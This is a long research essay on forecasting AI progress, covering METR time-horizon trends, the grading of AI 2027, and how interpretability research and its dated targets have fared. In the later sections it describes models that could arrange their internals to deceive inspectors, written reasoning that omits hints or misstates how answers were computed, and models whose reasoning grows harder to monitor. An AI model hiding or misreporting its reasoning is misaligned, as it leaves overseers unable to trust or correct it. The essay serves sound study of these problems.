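The estimated growth rate depends heavily on where the fit begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Among other recent estimates, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for the stricter 80% horizon, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four. Forecasters have to decide whether the speed-up since 2024 will last, and they can't yet tell from the data.

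Small differences in the doubling time become enormous over a decade. The table shows how many times the horizon would multiply.

| Years ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 11 | 64 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 380 | 33,000 | 86 |
| 10 | 145,000 | 1.07 billion | 7,400 |

Over ten years, task length would double 17.1 times at the slower rate and 30 times at the faster one, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 7,400. Even changing the doubling time from 7 months to 6.5 changes the ten-year result by a factor of 2.5. Starting from one-hour tasks, the slower rate leads to tasks that would take one person about 70 working years, and the faster rate to tasks that would take more than half a million. Neither figure means much as a description of a task, which is a reason to doubt that the trend will stay meaningful for that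 long.

Extrapolating a fast trend is better for predicting when a given level will be reached than for predicting the level at a given date, because the date is much less sensitive to the assumed growth rate. The growth that takes ten years at a seven-month doubling time takes 5.7 years at a four-month doubling time. A forecaster who can't decide between the two rates is therefore uncertain by a factor of 7,400 about the horizon in ten years, but by a factor of less than two about how long it will take to reach a given horizon.

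METR can no longer reliably measure the longest time horizons. In May 2026 it reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and cautioned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that are too long for the model as well as tasks it can do. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed relationship between task length and success rate. Suppose only ten tasks are long enough to be useful, and a model has a 50% chance of solving each. It has a 17% chance of solving three or fewer and a 17% chance of solving seven or more, and those results would suggest very different horizons.

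Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because skilled people have to attempt them. If horizons kept doubling every 89 days from February 2025, models would reach month-long tasks in December 2026, but METR can't check this with its current tasks. Measurement errors matter less for shorter horizons. In March 2026, METR corrected its method and reduced some recent horizon estimates by up to 20%, which is less than six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months.

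### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others, combined extrapolated trends with a detailed story. It described a fictional company that automates coding in early 2027 and develops superintelligence by the end of that year. The underlying model allowed for doublings that get faster over time.

In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 by comparing actual progress with predicted progress for each quantity. Progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If it continued at that rate, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

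The 65% depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 84%, the scenario's 2027 events would run from about spring 2027 to mid-2028. Using categories makes sense because they are mainly unsure what a given amount of computing power will achieve. It also made their scenario look worse, so there is little reason to suspect generous grading here.

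During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own forecasts to later dates. At the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. A reader who takes the title as their forecast will therefore overestimate their confidence in 2027.

The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but these are much harder to grade. Some were clear enough to check. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the authors estimated the actual lead at zero to two months. They also predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find many users, and judged this correct. Other predictions had little content. For example, the scenario described companies writing a document of rules for their models' behaviour, which the authors admit companies were already doing.

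One prediction was that deployed models would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted, and users had prompted only part of Grok's behaviour, so the prediction was left unresolved.

A reader of the grading complained that forecasts of benchmarks and revenue now get rigorous grades, but claims that a model is "aligned" remain "essentially unfalsifiable at the prediction stage". In the scenario, for example, fictional researchers can't tell whether their model is honest or has only learned to seem so, because interpretability isn't advanced enough. The authors' commentary on that passage covers only the chatbot incidents. They could hardly have graded the rest, because they never said what an advanced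 enough method would have to do.

### Reaching the threshold without the event

Even a perfect forecast of a trend may poorly predict the event the trend is meant to track. Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about three hours at 80%. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon would reach a given length at least nine months after the 50% horizon. Many jobs need a success rate well above 80%, so the lag for them could be much longer.

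METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with instructions and a way to score the result, while software engineers spend much of their time finding out what other people want and maintaining old systems. The *AI 2027* forecasters observed that by the end of 2025 AI was helping a lot with coding but less with other parts of AI research. But a system might transform research without doing everything a researcher does, so that change could come before the curve reaches the chosen level.

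Cotra's model has a similar gap. It estimates when developers could afford to train a transformative model, but they would still have to decide to do it, collect the data and make the training work. Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) apparently thought the gap was very large. Hadshar put their median forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, which gave a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070. When organisers asked the superforecasters directly for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, their median answer was 3.75%. They may have rejected Cotra's threshold, but part of the difference comes from the definition, because the direct question required the world economy to grow more than 15% beyond its previous peak in a single year. The same superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070.

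### Where extrapolation did better

Hadshar's comparison comes closest to testing the two methods directly against each other. The superforecasters expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but developers had exceeded that by mid-2023. Cotra's estimate of $1 billion for 2025 was too high, but proportionally much closer. Her 2022 estimate of computation per dollar was also more accurate, though she was estimating what large companies pay and the superforecasters were asked about retail prices. Using the superforecasters' median inputs in her model moves its median date from 2050 to about 2090.

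Cotra's spending forecast was better only partly because she extrapolated a trend. Her $1 billion figure was consistent with the rapid growth in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, but she also considered what companies such as Google could afford and how excited they were about deep learning. Many superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Both approaches relied on judgement, but hers allowed for continued rapid growth.

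The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress better than Cotra did. They expected the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition result to halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra expected a halving every two to three and a half years. Both forecasts were too slow for frontier AI, where a threefold yearly gain means the computation needed halves about every eight months.

For human-level AI, models have not generally given earlier dates than people. After Cotra's 2022 revision, Epoch AI compared five models with several forecasts based on people's judgement. The weighted average of the models had a median of 2089, mostly because several relied on historical analogies or counts of past insights. Metaculus forecasters gave 2039, the Samotsvety group 2043 and Cotra herself 2040, 12 years earlier than her biological anchors model. A survey of AI researchers gave 2059, which was later than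 her model's date. Forecasts have since moved towards the earlier dates, but that only shows that more people now agree with them.

Sarma and colleagues argue that trends in computing power have predictive value because they follow from hardware economics and large investments. The record so far supports this for inputs such as price and spending over a few years, but less so for test results. The simple trend rule that beat individual forecasters in the XPT was helped by the many questions about slow-moving quantities, and extrapolating the trend on the MATH benchmark would not have predicted the jump in 2022. In 2026, using METR's trend would have improved the experts' forecast only if they had chosen the recent doubling time, because their forecast already matched the old one.

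## Did interpretability research develop as its researchers expected?

Interpretability has no metric like METR's task horizon to extrapolate, and its researchers have seldom attached probabilities to their expectations. But they have often said which parts of a network are worth studying and what the obstacles are. Most of these statements had no date or resolution criterion, so they can't be given a Brier score. How they turned out still matters, because any forecast of what people will understand about networks in ten years has to assume something about the methods they will use.

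### Readable neurons and the turn to superposition

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues made three claims they called speculative: people can understand a network's features, people can understand its circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. If all three were right, researchers could study a network piece by piece, and what they learned would help them understand other networks.

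The claim that different networks learn the same features has a mixed record. Researchers have found curve detectors like InceptionV1's in other image networks. But in 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 language models that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that only 1–5% of neurons responded consistently to the same inputs in all five. This is stronger evidence against matching neurons than against matching features, because networks may learn the same features but spread them over their neurons differently.

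Researchers lost confidence fairly quickly that they could understand networks by reading individual neurons. They could not interpret many neurons in InceptionV1's later layers, and Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons in large language models seemed to match clean features only rarely. Superposition, a side observation in *Zoom In*, became the leading explanation for these neurons and the main obstacle to interpreting them. If it was right, looking at one neuron would reveal almost nothing, and researchers would have to separate the network's features before they could study any of them.

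*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* pointed out that a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Suppose a network represents one feature by activating two neurons together, and a second feature by activating the first neuron and suppressing the other. Each neuron now responds to both features. This isn't superposition, because the network has as many neurons as features and the features' directions are at right angles.

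In 2023 Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to deal with the large number of neurons in language models by having one model explain another. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron in GPT-2 XL was active, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to guess the neuron's activation on each word of other passages. The score was the correlation between its guesses and the real activations. About 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons scored above 0.7, which means the explanation accounted for at least half of the variation. The team expected better models to write better explanations, but found that the method worked worse on larger networks.

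### Sparse autoencoders get bigger

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to remove the obstacle. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. By contrast, the median neuron scored 0 on a scale that went up to 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

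Anthropic wrote in its summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* that, for the first time, it saw engineering rather than science as the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models. Outsiders were also impressed, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* said that Anthropic claimed to have looked inside an AI and "seen its soul".

The engineering of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) went well. In May 2024, Anthropic used them to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers turned it up, the model mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Other features, such as those for deception and bugs in code, seemed relevant to safety, but Anthropic called this part of the research very preliminary. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also designed SAEs that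 reconstructed a model's activity more accurately without using more features at a time, and Anthropic confirmed the improvement when it tried both designs.

However, even the largest SAEs missed many features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them. It estimated that finding all of the model's features this way would take far more computation than it took to train the model.

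In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important open problem, but he now listed five further problems. Sparse autoencoders missed features, and some concepts seemed to be spread over several layers, or over several attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Overlapping features also created meaningless connections, and researchers still had to work up from small parts to an explanation of the whole network.

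Anthropic's 2023 statement held up quite well if read literally. The next obstacle was engineering, and the company overcame much of it within eight months. But the hurdles Olah described were mostly scientific, so it was wrong to take the statement to mean that the difficult scientific problems had been solved.

### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made one of the few graded forecasts in the field. On 5 May 2024, he published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next sparse autoencoder (SAE) paper would and wouldn't do. That paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out 16 days later, and he graded his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024).

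Casper had been almost certain that the paper would present readable features (99%) and use some of them to edit the model's behaviour (95%). He gave an 80% chance that it would include a proof of concept for some useful type of task. He gave his other seven predictions probabilities of 5% to 25%, and most of them required more. One, for example, required Anthropic to match rival methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour. He judged that the first three predictions had come true and the other seven had not.

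These forecasts were excellent by the usual measure, with an average Brier score of about 0.02. All ten outcomes went the way he thought more likely. If they were independent, his own probabilities implied only about a one in four chance of that. But he chose the questions and judged the results himself, and several outcomes were nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to. The questions also concerned what one company would publish within a few weeks, which is much easier to foresee than what anyone will understand in ten years.

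Casper used his predictions mainly to grade the paper. He gave it 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it didn't do, where p was the probability he had stated. The total was −0.74, which is the three things it did minus the 3.74 that his probabilities added up to. He concluded that the paper had "underperformed my expectations", and began to worry that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

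The score is only weak evidence for that worry. If the outcomes were independent, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of about one, so a shortfall of 0.74 could easily be due to chance. One of Casper's readers was content for Anthropic to establish one kind of robustness first, and said he would be more likely to agree with Casper if the company made no significant progress on the others within a year. He also noted that outsiders could run some of the missing experiments but couldn't train SAEs on a model of that size.

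### Were sparse autoencoders useful?

Some of the practical tests that followed went badly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reported an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary probes did this almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that weren't in their training data. Probes limited to SAE features did worse. The team gave SAE research a lower priority, less than eight months after releasing more than 400 SAEs for other researchers to use. Later that year it gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim and turned to whatever methods helped with concrete problems.

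Other groups had similar trouble. On AxBench, a test of methods for detecting concepts and steering models, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than simple baselines. Chris Potts of Stanford, who helped build the test, mentions this result in *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a rap about the field. The first criticism in the verse on SAEs is that training them is more art than science.

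Features also turned out to be less specific than their names suggested. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams that mapped the same model also got different results. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* had argued earlier that the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations were mostly unrelated to the bridge, and that naming features after their strongest activations creates a false sense of security.

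The comparison with probes is a little unfair to SAEs, which have more to offer when nobody knows what to look for. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues studied a classifier that was supposed to recognise people's professions but relied partly on their gender. They removed the SAE features it used that a person judged irrelevant, and the classifier then worked better on new data. They also wrote that neurons were too hard to interpret for many uses of this kind, which most of the field already took for granted.

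### The cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata contributed as much to that assumption as almost anyone. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's project on explaining neurons. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), he argued that the field, himself included, had misread its founding evidence.

Cammarata's best-known example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which *Zoom In* had presented as a mixture of unrelated things. He noticed that a cat's pointed face and a car's front, viewed at an angle, are both V-shaped. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box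 Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train to the shapes it responds to. Cammarata says he spotted the pattern in about five seconds, after studying the network for thousands of hours.

On 30 October he revised the essay to make the more modest claim that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. A researcher still can't tell from this neuron alone whether the network has detected a cat. But if the V shape is the reason the neuron responds to both, the grouping isn't arbitrary.

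Explanations like this are easy to invent afterwards, because an imaginative reader could find a theme in almost any list. Dean Ball, who admires the essay, gives a made-up example in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. A neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated, but Italy produces them all. The test is whether the theme predicts how the neuron will respond to something new, and the V shape seems to do reasonably well. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron ignores a dobermann's face and a snail's shell.

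Cammarata also reconsidered the circuit that had introduced the idea of superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a spare combination of neurons for later layers to use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

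Cammarata's retraining experiments are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original InceptionV1's last layer made sense. He retrained the network with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should mix more unrelated concepts in each neuron, because it has fewer neurons to represent them. Cammarata found instead that smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. However, he judged interpretability himself, and results from an image-recognition network like InceptionV1 may not carry over to language.

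Some neurons do respond to several things, and Cammarata proposes an explanation he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then begins responding to others that resemble it in some way. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The patterns it now detects look unrelated unless you know the order in which it learned them.

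### From 1.7% to 90%

The numbers in the debate seem to show a huge improvement in three years.

| Share | Model | What counted as success | What researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | An explanation predicted the neuron's activations with a correlation above 0.7 | All 307,200 neurons |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning | A random sample of 500 neurons |
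| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | A neuron "pole" has one main job, often with small related offshoots | A preliminary audit |

The first two figures at least concern the same model, and the sample of 500 is large enough to give a margin of error of only about four percentage points. But the two studies measured different things. In 2023 a neuron counted only if a short explanation let GPT-4 predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word. A neuron with one main meaning could still fail that test if the explanation was badly worded or GPT-4 couldn't judge how strong the response should be. Better tools and the easier standard probably each account for part of the rise from 1.7% to 70%. Separating their effects would require applying one standard to the same neurons with both the old tools and the new.

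The 90% figure is even less comparable to the original. It comes from a much newer model, and Cammarata thinks neurons in larger models have narrower meanings that are easier to recognise. It is also a percentage of poles, not neurons. In many modern language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each direction is a pole. A neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative therefore counts as two successes. If 90% of poles have one meaning, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one meaning at each pole, and some of those will have two meanings in total.

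Another 7% or so of poles have two related functions, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He admits that these shares depend on the cut-off for weak activations and on what a person counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. If he looks only at strong activations in the small samples he has studied most closely, about 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures. He didn't want to give a single score, but early reviewers asked for one.

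Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised the essay but said the 1.7% and 90% figures were not directly comparable. *NeuronScope* (2026), by another group, gives a very different picture of neurons. Its method breaks the text that activates a neuron into simple conditions and groups those by similarity. In one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the method found about five meanings per neuron. Its threshold for splitting meanings may be too strict, or Cammarata's may be too loose, and we can't tell which from either count.

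### Objections and replies

The essay excited many people, many of them at OpenAI. One employee said it might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". Their enthusiasm may be sincere, but OpenAI had spent recent months discussing whether to acquire Goodfire or partner with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, was among those who merely called it "fine", according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

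Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. He objects, among other things, that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata replies that it matters little whether closely related meanings count as one or two. He cares more about why they share a neuron, because related meanings, unlike arbitrary ones, give a researcher something to follow.

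A later study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), gives him some support. It looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what activates it. One neuron adds "John" in response to questions about both the fourth Gospel's author and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would look like a mixture of unrelated concepts. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The study came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that did most to popularise SAEs, so it is at least independent of Goodfire.

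Nanda's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that researchers who can say what each neuron does may still not have the complete picture, because neurons can mean something different in combination. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. One of Google's Gemma 3 models has about 1.3 million neurons, which makes nearly 900 billion pairs, not counting groups of three or more. Most of those pairs are presumably irrelevant, but nobody has a list of the ones that matter.

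Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He also thinks neurons will get easier to explain as more of them are explained, as with clues in a crossword, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those of its neighbours. That could be right, but he calls the strongest version of this idea highly speculative.

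Potts dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch. That was fair, given the evidence on language models in October, but Goodfire published experiments on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each word or part of a word to a few of many sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those sub-networks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then described each neuron, and a judge model used the description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

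Under the scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, a 2.9% rise in error is roughly what a developer would get from training with 40% less computation. The best-known sparse autoencoder result on GPT-4 was equivalent to losing about 90% of the training computation, so neurons do well by comparison, although the two experiments aren't closely matched.

The 95% accuracy is less impressive, because a rough description is enough to recognise text about baseball among random passages. Predicting which passages about baseball activate the neuron would be harder. In a stricter test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones based on its description. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible simulation could.

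Goodfire acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and its descriptions work best on the strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. People made the same complaint about Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature. Goodfire has a better answer than Anthropic had in 2024, since it showed that the model can do without most of the weak activations. But a rare behaviour could depend on activations that barely affect average error, and safety researchers worry most about rare behaviours.

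The results on sparsity also came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a pseudonymous group, reports measurements of 23 open models. The group counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each word or part of a word to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So even if bigger models have clearer neurons, a researcher has about 20 times as many to account for. The group also found that the share in Goodfire's own test model was 12–18%, not 7.8%, when they included a part of the network that Goodfire had left untouched. The group is now testing the 90% claim directly.

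Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, gave the most severe assessment. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His estimate is compatible with the 90% figure because a label for a neuron describes when it fires or what it adds, while the inner workings include how millions of neurons together produce an answer. Shone and Dunlap found, for example, that getting a model to state one fact wrongly usually takes changes to many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

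Superposition has survived better than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests. The layers of a language model communicate by adding their outputs to a shared list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL that list has 1,600 entries, and 307,200 neurons write to it. They can't all write in directions at right angles to each other, so their outputs must overlap unless most of the neurons repeat each other. The new evidence mainly counts against the idea that individual neurons are arbitrary mixtures. Some of it predates Cammarata's essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features.

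### Forecasts that outlive their tools

Goodfire's work shows how quickly the favoured tools change. In 2025, its *On Optimism for Interpretability* argued that understanding AI was achievable, and pointed to SAEs, related networks called transcoders, and methods for splitting up a model's weights. In 2026, its *The world inside neural networks* called the evidence for curved structures "abundant and undeniable", citing models that arrange the days of the week in a loop. By October the company was promoting single neurons. These ideas are compatible and may all be partly right, but a forecast based on any one of them would have needed revising within about a year.

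Pessimists had the same problem. Cammarata was pessimistic about interpretability research when he left it, largely because of neurons that he now considers readable. In 2024, The Algorithmic Bridge's *No One Knows How AI Works* quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed that people understood "maybe" 3% of how neural networks work. Hilton's figure two years later is at least 300 times lower. Neither figure was a measurement, so forecasters can't infer a trend from them.

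Some pessimism about interpretability didn't depend on the tools available. In October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said he doubted, for fundamental reasons, that people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, though they might find interesting clues. Xataka's article on Cammarata, *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*, quotes the remark. Finding neurons that are easier to interpret is only slight evidence against Bengio's view, since he allowed for clues.

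Single neurons fell out of favour about two years after *Zoom In*, and Google DeepMind moved away from SAEs less than 18 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Linear probes, which date from 2016, have lasted much longer, perhaps because researchers claim less for them. An optimist in October 2023 would have expected SAEs to keep improving until they explained whole models, and a pessimist in March 2025 would have concluded from their failures that the field had failed. Instead of forecasting the future of SAEs, both would have done better to forecast what people would be able to predict or repair in a network by a given date, using any method.

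## Which dated interpretability targets have been met?

Dated targets for interpretability are rare, and by early December 2026 nobody had clearly met one. Of seven prominent targets, two have reached their deadlines, and both were partly met. The other five have deadlines between the end of 2026 and 2035. The targets require very different amounts of understanding, so meeting one may be only weak evidence that another will be met.

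### From one circuit to a whole model

In June 2022 Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, sorted possible interpretability achievements by difficulty in *A Transparency and Interpretability Tech Tree*. Best-case transparency means explaining some part of a model, whichever part is readable. Worst-case transparency means answering questions about the whole model, such as whether it has a certain goal anywhere. Hubinger also separated honest models from deceptive ones, which might arrange their internals to mislead an inspector. He then distinguished three ways developers might use a tool: to inspect a finished model, to follow its development during training, or, most ambitiously, to train the model to pass the tool's checks while keeping the tool's results accurate.

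Showing that a model contains no plan to deceive its users is harder than explaining a single circuit, because researchers must check every part of the model without a miss. Suppose a researcher can correctly interpret 90% of a model's neurons, and a harmful plan depends on 20 neurons. If the errors are independent, the chance of interpreting all 20 correctly is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

The dated targets fall at different points in this range. Eliezer Yudkowsky's market question for 2026 requires only one best-case success, though of an unusual kind. Anthropic's goal for October 2026 was to obtain some useful information that behavioural tests don't provide. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 2027 as the date for tools that detect most of a model's problems, a target much closer to worst-case transparency. OpenAI's 2023 plan required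 methods that would work on systems far smarter than the people checking them.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set the oldest target. It is hard to place on Hubinger's scale because DARPA wanted explanations that help users, and an explanation can do that without describing what happens inside the network.

| Target | Due | Stated confidence | Criterion | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
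| DARPA: users understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems | 2021 | None | Experiments with users, no pass mark | Explanations helped on some tasks | Partly met |
| Anthropic: interpretability adds "meaningful signal" to behavioural tests | 1 October 2026 | Moderate | Only the wording itself | Anthropic reports regular use, but no comparison | Partly met |
| Yudkowsky's market: a useful, unfamiliar pattern found inside a language model | End of 2026 | 26% in May 2026 | Yudkowsky's judgement | A few debatable candidates | Open |
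| Amodei: interpretability can "reliably detect most model problems" | 2027 | A goal, with no probability | None | Auditors find some planted problems, but not reliably | Open |
| OpenAI: solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2027 | "Optimistic" | Convince the research community | OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 | Open, but abandoned |
| Survey of researchers: users can know the true reasons for AI systems' choices | 2028 | 20% of respondents gave better than even odds | The AI explains its own decisions correctly | Models often leave out what influenced them | Open |
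| Amodei: an "MRI for AI" | 2030–2035 | Would "bet strongly" on it | None | Promising methods, but no general scan | Open |

Nobody can calculate a Brier score from this list yet, because the two targets that have come due had no numerical probabilities. The market's 26% will probably be the first probability that can be checked against a clear outcome.

### DARPA and OpenAI

DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. The agency planned to measure whether explanations satisfied users, gave them an accurate picture of the system, improved their work and helped them decide when to trust it. It didn't publish a score that would count as success.

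David Gunning, who started the programme, and three colleagues reviewed the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021). They reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading them could make it worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. Different users also needed different kinds of explanation.

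The programme produced new methods, a public toolkit and a lot of evidence about users, but not a general way to tell people when to trust an AI system. Its main aim was never to reverse-engineer networks, so its partial success is weak evidence about mechanistic interpretability.

Users may also like an explanation that is false. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. Some kinds of map barely changed when they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, so those maps couldn't have shown much of what the network had learned.

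In July 2023, OpenAI set a far more ambitious target: to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, using a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the work, planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. They also wanted AI systems to search other models' internals for problems, which OpenAI called automated interpretability.

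OpenAI set a better criterion than most. It said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine-learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that it had been solved. OpenAI was optimistic but admitted that it might fail, and it gave no probability.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team. Leike complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The target is still open because the deadline is seven months away, but it depended on a team and budget that no longer exist. A forecaster who gave OpenAI a 20% chance in 2023 should have lowered that number in 2024.

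Automated interpretability has done better than the OpenAI plan it was part of, since AI agents now routinely label neurons. But OpenAI wanted such agents to find dangerous internals in a superhuman system, which is much harder.

### Will users know the true reasons by 2028?

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 20% of the AI researchers who responded thought it more likely than not that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. The AI would have to explain its internal decision-making correctly, in a way people could understand.

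The evidence since then mostly supports the sceptical majority. In 2025 Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions along with hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1.

Another Anthropic study looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. The model got the right answer, but when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which didn't match the computation they had found.

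More recent models may reveal even less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A separate tool that read the model's internals might still give users the true reasons by 2028. It wouldn't count on a strict reading of the survey question, because the AI itself has to do the explaining. But Grace and colleagues asked what would be "possible for users", and many respondents may not have thought about where the explanation would come from.

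### Yudkowsky's market

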